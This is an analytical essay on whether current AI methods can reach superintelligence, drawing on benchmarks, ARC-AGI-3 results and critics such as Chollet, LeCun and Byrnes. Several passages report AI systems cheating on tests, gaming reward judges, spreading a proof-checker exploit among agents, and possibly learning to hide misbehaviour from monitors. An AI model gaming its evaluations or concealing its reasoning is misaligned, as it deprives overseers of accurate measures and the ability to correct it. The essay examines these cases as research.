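The first rule may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. The last rule gives it credit for finding leaks in the test. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and there were few long tasks to begin with. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

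The test mostly showed how willing the model was to cheat, and METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of its capability. METR still concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues expect the difficulty of measuring success to become a general obstacle between AGI and superintelligence, and call it the evaluation problem. Strong optimisation quickly makes a fixed benchmark useless for measuring progress. Automatic scoring is designed for behaviour that its makers expected, so a large group of agents that fails by ordinary means may find wrong methods that the scoring doesn't detect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Genewein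 and colleagues think this is unlikely to be an isolated incident. Evaluation becomes harder once systems are better than people, because there are no human solutions to compare with and people can't review the work fast enough.

There are two proposed ways around this problem. The first is to generate tests automatically, for example by having systems compete in zero-sum games or having one system set problems for another. This can produce new tests as fast as compute allows, but nobody knows how to choose a practical set of them that would measure general intelligence rather than skill at those particular contests. The second is to use an open-ended goal that requires general intelligence, such as scientific progress. Such a goal is much closer to what people want, but the feedback is sparse, slow and noisy.

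AI systems might also watch each other. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others. The researchers who ran the study think that giving such whistleblowers real powers could have contained the cheating. Someone would still have to make sure that the cheating agents couldn't persuade or recruit the whistleblowers.

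### Stalled capability or the wrong goal

Bad feedback could stop systems from becoming more capable, or it could produce very capable systems that pursue the wrong thing. Only the first possibility would weaken the argument that more optimisation leads to superintelligence.

Under R1-Zero's training method, a model learns nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward. A model that finds a template which always earns full marks from the judge therefore stops improving at medicine or storytelling. If most valuable tasks can be gamed this way, poor feedback is a serious obstacle to superintelligence. Scaling alone can't remove it, because more compute only helps the model find the template sooner.

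Other shortcuts require real ability. Extracting an answer from a protected test environment, for example, takes skilled software work. If developers close the easy leaks but continue to reward whatever passes, only harder exploits still work, and training makes the model better at finding them. The model then keeps becoming more capable, but it uses that capability to raise its score. Poor feedback of this kind gives little reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible, but what a superintelligent system would do becomes a considerable worry.

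Both could happen in the same system. It might become superhuman at programming, where most of the feedback is good, and use that ability to get high scores on strategic tasks where it has learned little about what people wanted.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which could have taught the model to conceal its intentions. But METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The amount of detected cheating is also a proxy for honesty, so training a model to lower it may make the model honest or may only teach it to hide its cheating.

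## Whether skill at many tasks becomes general intelligence

People can learn skills that nobody prepared them for. A system could be expert at thousands of tasks and still lack this ability if its developers had prepared it for each one. Several well-known critics think language models are roughly in this position, though they disagree about what the models lack.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

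François Chollet stated the objection precisely in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that skill is only the output of intelligence. In his view, developers can produce as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, by building in knowledge of the task or by training on unlimited examples. According to The Decoder, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

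In outline, his formula for the intelligence a system shows on one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution that a system contains before it starts learning the task, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much the simplest program that handles the training cases would have to change to handle later ones. If that program already handles them, the system scores zero however well it performs. A system that needs 20 times as much prior knowledge and experience as another to reach the same skill, under equally difficult conditions, scores a twentieth as much. The full measure averages over many tasks and gives more weight to those that people value. Nobody can compute it exactly, because it depends on the lengths of the shortest possible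 programs.

Chollet offered this as a useful definition, not the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that such learning is a sign of it. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine could meet his definition while learning a thousand times less efficiently than people, provided it had enough data. Chollet's objection therefore matters most for tasks that have little data or that nobody could have foreseen.

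### What happened when models met new games

Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, designed the ARC-AGI-3 games to test how efficiently a system learns. For each level, the scoring formula divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1 percent. The formula counts only actions that change the game, so a model isn't penalised for thinking longer.

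Early results fitted Chollet's view well. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which people wrote software to help Claude Opus 4.6 play one game. The model scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the software had done the learning, and what they learned about the first game didn't help the model with the second.

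GPT-6 Astra did much better in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for puzzle skill. On 96 percent of levels, Astra with OpenAI's own memory features used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could complete the games.

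Chollet said beforehand that rapid improvement on the test would mean real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He later said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and he brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes the company has reached AGI.

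ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but its games have fixed rules and definite goals. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers only fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had already warned that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

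Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that other critics attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation can't explain most of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3, which also appears with the standard software that ARC Prize uses for every company's models.

A better objection comes from Chollet's own formula, which counts priors as well as experience. The test counts only what a player does in the game, and nobody has measured how much relevant knowledge Astra brought from its training. In 2019 Chollet wrote that developers shouldn't use such tests on systems with more extensive priors than people have. The result is good evidence that Astra can learn small, unfamiliar games from very little practice, but it doesn't show that Astra's training was an efficient way to acquire that ability.

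### How much practice people and machines need

Driving is the usual example of how quickly people learn. A writer for the publication Transformer logged 50 supervised hours in Florida before her driving test. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the real miles alone come to about 6.7 million hours, or over 130,000 times as much practice as she had.

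This comparison is unfair to Waymo in some ways. The cars drove many of those miles while carrying passengers, so the total doesn't measure how much practice they needed. The learner in Florida had already spent about 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and watching other people drive. And a company can copy a trained network to every car it builds, but each person has to learn separately. If 200 million people each practised for 50 hours, they would spend 10 billion hours in total, 1,500 times as long as Waymo's cars have spent on real roads.

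The gap is similar in size for language. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words, or very roughly 290 million tokens. The base model behind DeepSeek-R1 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as many. It also learned many more languages and subjects than any person knows, so it didn't need all that text just to learn to speak. Still, the methods Kim and colleagues tested for getting more out of limited text reduced the amount needed by only about a factor of five.

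A common reply is that evolution did most of the training in advance. People are born with what Chollet calls core knowledge, which includes the expectation that objects persist and don't pass through each other, and some sense of number, space and other creatures' goals. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, so the fair comparison is between how many examples a pretrained model and an adult each need to learn something new.

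But evolution can't have supplied much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or less than 800 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 180 times as much space. Chollet adds that evolution passes on information slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time, so no one inherits knowledge of traffic lights. Evolution more probably supplied a good way of learning and a small set of useful assumptions. This explains why people need so little practice, but it also supports the critics' suspicion that the brain has a better learning method than gradient descent.

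This may not matter for a company with enough data, but it matters a great deal for slow experiments and business strategy, where results are scarce.

### Learning on the job

Language models also don't keep what they learn while people are using them. Bostrom compared working with one to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has compared teaching a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. The notes can describe the fingering, but not how it feels to get the breath right. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks sleep turns some of the day's experiences into lasting changes in a person's brain. Models lack a similar process, he suggests,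 and start every conversation with the same parameters.

Developers could keep training a model on each day's work, but gradient descent usually needs many examples to learn something reliably, and training on new material can damage older abilities. A company that serves millions of people with one set of parameters also can't let every customer change it. So developers mostly rely on written notes and on the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

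The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that better memory of this sort can help greatly. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software compressed long conversations.

| Reasoning setting | With notes only | With reasoning kept and compressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
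| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra kept its reasoning, it did far better on the lowest setting than on the highest setting with notes alone. It also used 49 percent fewer tokens in total on games it solved both ways. Some of the apparent inability to learn was evidently due to forgetting.

But these games are short compared with a job. Suppose an hour of office work produces 10,000 tokens that might matter later. A year of 2,000 hours would then produce 20 million. Software would have to discard or compress 95 percent of them to fit a context window of a million tokens, before it was clear which details would matter. A search tool could retrieve old records, but it works best when the query already specifies what to find. Skills that people learn through practice and can't easily put into words, like Patel's saxophone technique, might not be in the records.

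Genewein and colleagues say the present approach lacks continual learning but could evolve to include it. The games support this for memory within a task. They don't test lasting changes to a model's parameters, so they don't show whether it could keep improving at a job for a year.

### Three rival designs

LeCun thinks the trouble starts with what language models predict. A network that had to predict every pixel of a video of a tree would waste effort on the exact movement of each leaf. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) instead compresses its input into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change. He wants to combine this with a second system that acts, observes the results and plans by predicting what different actions would do. According to Transformer, Meta built a version called V-JEPA 2, and a robot using it could move objects it had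 not seen before on command. So far, this kind of planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, now hopes to make it general.

Astra's notes weaken the claim that a language model can't represent how a world works. In each game, Astra recorded the objects, their positions and the effects of its actions in a compact algebraic notation it had devised, and used these notes to plan. But a small game with exact rules is much easier to describe than a kitchen, so LeCun may still be right about the physical world.

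Marcus has argued for many years that AI needs explicit symbols and rules alongside neural networks. A rule for reversing a list works on any list, while a network that has learned to do it from examples may fail on an unusual one. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he pointed out that xAI's Grok 3 had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still gave him a confident account of an earthquake in Montana that never happened. He thought reasoning models would help mostly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data.

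Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra, an OpenAI product, builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is, and that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in a bet he made in 2024 with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The same result could also support his opponents. OpenAI hasn't published how Astra works, but if its training produced the symbols without anyone building them in, then networks can acquire what Marcus said they lacked. The small network that learned modular addition had already found an exact rule in this way.

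Reliability has improved but remains poor on some tests. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra's hallucination rate on one test of factual knowledge fell from 92 percent to 51 percent. OpenAI's own figure, presumably from a different test, is much lower. The Next Web reports that the figure was 4.2 percent at launch, changed to 2 percent later that day and then went back to 4.2 percent.

Sutton objects to learning from human records. He wants agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, and to keep learning throughout their lives. Temporal difference learning, a method he developed with Andrew Barto in the 1980s, compares successive predictions. If an agent estimates its chance of winning at 40 percent and one move later at 55 percent, it raises its estimate for the earlier position without waiting for the game to end. Researchers later found that the brain's dopamine system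 appears to use the same algorithm. AlphaZero is still the best demonstration that a machine can learn without human examples, but it played games with exact rules and a clear winner. Nobody has shown that an agent could get anything like a language model's breadth from experience alone.

### The argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that the brain runs a powerful learning algorithm that language models lack. He thinks developers are making up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

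Byrnes's evidence is that about 8 billion people share nearly the same brain design, and none of them needs a redesign to learn a new trade. Someone who decides to run a restaurant starts working and figures it out, without anyone first collecting millions of restaurant managers' emails or building a simulated restaurant to practise in. People can learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, and deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language together without having one to imitate. The genome that specifies the brain is small and has changed little since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, so most of what people do today can't be built in. Byrnes thinks this ability comes from the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out nearly random.

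Readers of his argument had several replies:

- The cortex may do much the same thing as a transformer, since both build a model of the world by predicting. The missing parts would then be other brain structures, such as those that handle motivation, and developers could perhaps add equivalents to a language model. Beren Millidge has said that machine learning has already found many of the cortex's secrets.
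- Several quite different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that the learning algorithm isn't the bottleneck. Another reader answered that they might all share the same limitation.
- A small genome doesn't make the brain simple, because a lot of its structure may arise as it grows.
- Reinforcement learning with automatic checks lets models go beyond what people have written. The proofs of late 2026 have made this reply much stronger than it was at the time.
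- If AI systems can collect the data and build the practice environments themselves, it may not matter that people learn in a different way. Byrnes answered that this work is often slow and expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data doesn't exist.

The last exchange seems the most important. If a model could prepare itself for any new job within a day, few employers would care that its method was clumsy. Byrnes believes language models will never run large projects without human help, but he did not argue for this. The human brain is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that a worse one can't produce the same results with far more data and compute.

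### Evidence that the skills are connected

Practice at one task clearly helps language models with others, which it would do little of if developers had trained each skill separately. For example, if someone invents three words, explains them in a prompt and asks for a story that uses them, the model will usually write one, even though its parameters stay the same. This is called in-context learning. GPT-3 could already do it, and Astra's play on unfamiliar games is a much longer example.

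The best models are also strong in fields that have little in common. OpenAI says that Astra leads in mathematics, computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. But Pixel Magazine notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 does better on almost all coding tests, and that Astra has slipped on tests of banking support and reasoning over long documents. Even so, no earlier kind of program came close to expert level in so many unrelated subjects.

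Test scores also tend to rise together, which makes a single capability scale like that of Ho, Denain and colleagues useful. People's results on different intelligence tests are similarly correlated, and psychologists call the common factor g. But a common factor doesn't have to be a single general ability. Chollet points out that people who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, yet no athlete could survive on Venus. In AI, scores may rise together simply because developers use more compute and add training data for every subject at once.

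People are also less general than they seem. They can find nearly the shortest route through a few points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. General intelligence therefore can't require competence at every conceivable task. A few strange failures don't prove that a system lacks it, though failures at ordinary human work are more serious.

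Enthusiasts also say that developers can work around whatever is missing with memory, tools and more compute. Whether this counts as generality depends on who does the adapting. When people wrote software to help Opus 4.6 with one game, they learned little about the model from its score. In another experiment that ARC Prize describes, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program that found routes. It then added others for combat and for guards that moved, and one that checked its predictions against what it saw. A system that builds its own workarounds has much of the flexibility that Chollet's definition requires, although in each of these games it could quickly see whether a workaround had succeeded.

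### What each objection would rule out

| Objection | What it would rule out if correct | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet: skill isn't efficient learning | Inferring general intelligence from skill at tasks that developers prepared for | Systems that learn new tasks efficiently, including networks that write programs |
| Networks need too much data | Superhuman ability where data is scarce, unless training becomes more efficient | Better learning methods, or pretraining that makes later learning fast |
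| Models don't keep what they learn | Long jobs that depend on experience, for models with fixed parameters and poor memory | Better memory, or training that continues during use |
| LeCun: text prediction gives a poor model of the world | Human-level AI from language models alone | Other kinds of deep learning |
| Marcus: networks need symbols | Reliable general intelligence from networks alone | Networks combined with symbolic programs |
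| Sutton: agents must learn from experience | Getting there mainly by imitating people | Reinforcement learning, with or without deep networks |
| Byrnes: the brain has a better algorithm | Superintelligence from language models, even with additions | A different kind of AI, closer to the brain |

Most of these objections count against "scaling alone", and Byrnes's also counts against any version of "deep learning with additions" centred on a language model. None counts against "some route", and Byrnes's supports it, because if a brain can learn so much from so little, a machine using the same kind of algorithm might need far less data and compute than language models do.

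## Whether human level is a ceiling

Premise 4 of the argument says that nothing special happens at human level. The most obvious reason to doubt it is that pretraining teaches a network to continue text that people wrote, which would seem to produce, at best, a machine that writes as well as they do.

### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replies that predicting a particular text is a different task from producing a plausible one. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is much harder. Similarly, scientists write a results section by reporting what they measured, but a model can predict that section well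 only if it can work out how the experiment went. A model also has to know a writer well to predict which spelling mistakes they will make, even though the writer makes them without trying.

Training therefore still rewards improvement after a model passes human level. Commenters on the essay mostly accepted this, but some objected to its stronger claim that a language model's training task is harder than being a human. Human tasks such as playing chess have no maximum at human level either. Rewarding an ability also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't learn to factor large numbers.

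A model may also be able to work out more than its writing shows. A model that could predict people's mistakes perfectly would reproduce them when it continued their text, because they are the most likely continuation. Developers would need to train it further, or use it differently, to get its best answer.

### How a chess model beat its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, looked for a case in which imitation alone beats the people imitated. They trained small transformers on chess games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next move, without being told the rules or rewarded for winning. The models limited to players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95 percent against one rated 1000.

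The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move, including blunders, as often as it predicts a person would. Near zero, it always plays the most probable move. Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the best move and the others divide equally among six bad ones. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40 percent of the time. Near zero, it plays that move every time, because more players choose it than any other.

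Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that perfectly matches the average of its experts can't beat the best of them without a lower sampling temperature. In the games they analysed, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The model gained mainly by avoiding blunders at critical moments.

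Voting doesn't help when most players make the same mistake. If 40 percent fall for a tempting blunder and 30 percent find the best move, a model at low temperature blunders every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, probably because their play varied less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 involves more than random errors. They also say their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts can't.

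Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, used invented facts to show how far averaging can go when errors are independent. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20 percent of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on what these experts wrote answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer was the most common one.

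They describe two other ways for a model to surpass each of its sources:

- People write more about subjects they know, so a model learns law mostly from lawyers and cryptography mostly from cryptographers.
- A model can combine facts that no single person knows. A lawyer and a cryptographer can together work out whether a ban on some algorithm would be legal, and a model that has learned from both might do so alone.

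These methods could make a model superhuman in breadth and reliability, but they all start from knowledge that somebody already has. Self-play doesn't start from such knowledge. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to imitate, and it reached a vastly superhuman level in three days using only the rules and the results of its own games. The limits of imitation therefore don't apply to reinforcement learning when results can be checked reliably, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 also suggest.

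### The abstraction barrier

A more subtle worry is that models may be unable to form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts, because an agent with experience must first connect symbols to physical reality. Language models get ideas such as force and causality from people, who extracted them from observation over thousands of years. The models may be superhuman only in how quickly they recombine those ideas and how many they remember.

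The report describes a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as usual, but with no science from Newton's time or later. Such a model seems highly unlikely to work out general relativity starting without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. But no person of that period could have done it either. People needed centuries of work and measurements that nobody had yet made, so the thought experiment compares one model with a whole civilisation.

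Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test, which is to give a system the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it comes up with general relativity. He said in 2025 that the answer was clearly no. Nearly every physicist of 1900 would also have failed, so a system that fails falls short of Einstein but could still be well above the human average.

Small networks provide some evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis. The transformer that learned modular addition received numbers as unrelated symbols. It learned to place them on circles because this worked, although nobody had given it that idea. Lerchner could answer that people had already turned the problem into symbols, whereas a scientist must first decide what to measure and name.

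Two projects have trained models on historical text. One produced GPT-1900, which learned from 22 billion tokens written before 1900. The project then trained it further on physics, and after that on explaining observations that contradict the physics of the time, such as the photoelectric effect. One version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, according to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. But the people who chose those observations knew which ones had led to modern physics, and finding the important contradiction is a large part of making a discovery. The standard base model was also trained on some text from after 1900, according to the card for another version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

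The other project trained a model with 13 billion parameters on text from before 1931. The software developer Simon Willison reports that the team wants to find out whether such models can come up with things first invented after their training data ends, and whether they can be taught to program. Learning to program would show that a model can be taught a concept missing from its training data, but not that it can discover one.

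A convincing success would need clean training data, no hints about which puzzle matters, and a new concept that correctly predicts observations the model hasn't seen. A failure would be harder to interpret, since GPT-1900 was trained on less than 1/600 as much text as DeepSeek-R1's base model and might fail simply because it is weak. Researchers could check this by training a model of the same size on the same amount of modern text, then testing whether it can use relativity when someone explains it. If that model can't, GPT-1900's failure would not be evidence for or against the abstraction barrier.

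### Problems that stay hard for any intelligence

Some limits apply to every possible mind. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the minimum energy needed for computation and questions that no program can answer. None of these puts a ceiling near human level. For example, nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second at most, about three million times slower than light.

Computational complexity might put the ceiling much lower. For some problems, the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that even an enormous computer can solve only slightly larger cases than an ordinary one. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 20. Critics such as the technology writer Ramez Naam have used such cases to argue that even a very powerful AI would do only a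 little better than people.

Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the proofs are mostly about finding perfect answers to the worst possible cases, which people rarely need. By 2007, a computer had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision does well once somebody puts barcodes on the floor. The theory also leaves out constant factors such as hardware speed by design, so two agents facing the same hard problem can still perform very differently. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that machines would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave people.

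Gwern adds that small advantages can have large consequences, especially if they compound. Someone who wins 55 percent of games wins a match of 101 games about 84 percent of the time, and a match of 1,001 games 99.9 percent of the time. This is a strong reply where AI systems compete with people, in markets or in war. It is weaker for a problem like curing a disease, where being slightly better than humans may not be enough.

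Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to predict because tiny measurement errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, however intelligent the forecaster. The time experiments take also limits how much intelligence can speed up research. If a biologist spends a fifth of a project thinking and the rest waiting for cells to grow, a machine that thinks instantly shortens the project by only a fifth, unless it finds a way to learn the same thing from fewer experiments.

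### Whether intelligence can outgrow its situation

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone can't raise it without limit. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

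Chollet argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without patterns. If every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row don't help predict the next toss. In the real world they suggest a biased coin, and a method that looks for such patterns does well in many different situations. A method that can also recognise a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails is more general still. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and people aren't at the top of the scale.

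Chollet also wrote that human intelligence is specialised in being human, and doubted that a human brain could control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky accepted that the brain's movement areas might not be able to, but he expected people to learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. He also pointed out that humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon.

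The essay's best evidence for the role of culture is that children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky thinks this shows only that children reliably had company as humans evolved, so evolution did not select for brains that could do without it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any of the culture that human players depend on.

Yudkowsky is more convincing than Chollet about generality, but Go is a poor guide to how much any mind can achieve without data, tools and cooperation. Chollet's argument probably holds for the speed of progress, since a cleverer machine would still have to wait for experiments and factories. It is less persuasive as an argument for a ceiling, because language models start with much of human culture and developers keep giving them more tools.

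### Speed, copies and swarms

Even if all these worries are right and no single AI system ever becomes cleverer than a capable person, developers could still run many fast copies of one. The definition of superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues use involves tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If there were 30,000 experts, they would do 300,000 years of work. Matching that in one year would take 300,000 copies at human speed, or 3,000 copies running a hundred times faster. The report cites a rough estimate that the number of AI instances could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 copies would become 300,000 in less than two years.

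This arithmetic assumes that the work divides neatly and that copies are as useful as different people. The chess results give a reason to doubt this, because a hundred copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and so are less able to correct each other by voting than a hundred players with different weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel and specialise little, and they leave open whether nearly identical agents can be much more intelligent together than alone. However, copies can share what they learn far more quickly than people can, and one coordinator could in effect talk to all of them.

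Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents increases speed much more than intelligence. In the experiments he compares, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents rises, and may stop altogether. He finds that these gains are far smaller than models of an intelligence explosion assume. He also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. A shortage of computers for the experiments could have the same effect, so this isn't a clean test of what more agents can add.

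Probability explains part of the pattern. If each copy independently has a one in a million chance of solving a problem, a million copies have a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If a harder problem lowers each copy's chance to one in a billion, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.1 percent. Agents that build on each other's partial results can do much better, provided they can tell which ones are good.

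OpenAI's swarm did up to 100 agent-years of work on the Navier–Stokes equations in 88 hours. Without a comparison run using one agent or a hundred, we can't tell whether the swarm solved something a few agents never could or only finished sooner. Naam admits there is less experimental data than he would like, and his curve for a billion agents is an extrapolation. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving.

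Even if Naam is right, a swarm that only adds speed could outperform large organisations at work that many people can share. It would have much more trouble with a problem that requires an idea none of its members is likely to have.

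## Whether progress would be smooth, and how long it can last

Even if nothing stops AI at human level, progress beyond it could be steady, abrupt or short-lived. People who expect a smooth path may mean that measured capability will rise at a steady rate, that today's kind of system will get there without a new paradigm, or that no system will suddenly leap far ahead of its predecessors. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a new paradigm might only slightly speed up the rise in measured capability. Or language models might improve steadily for years until someone finds a different method that overtakes them within months.

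### Two measures of the pace

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the single scale devised by Ho, Denain and colleagues to more than 50 benchmarks. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, then choose the numbers that best fit the observed scores under this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Many models have scores on several of the benchmarks, and these overlaps put old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones on the same scale.

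On this index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 scored 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Progress therefore sped up once, roughly when reasoning models arrived, and has been nearly linear since.

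However, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Under the formula above, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant, so linear growth on the index means exponential growth in the odds. Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess programs have similarly improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

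METR's time horizon is measured in a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
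| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, and cheating spoiled its later attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. The series therefore stopped giving reliable values just as the question of acceleration became most interesting. The first three values also predate a correction that lowered recent results by up to 20 percent.

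The pace before then is also uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months at first, and about every three months since 2024. Anthropic has since put the doubling time at roughly four months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach about six weeks of full-time work by mid-2028 if it doubled every seven months. It would reach ten months with four-month doublings, and four years with three-month doublings.

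### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Particular abilities could still change suddenly even if general capability improves steadily. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In the paper's examples, which include multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply.

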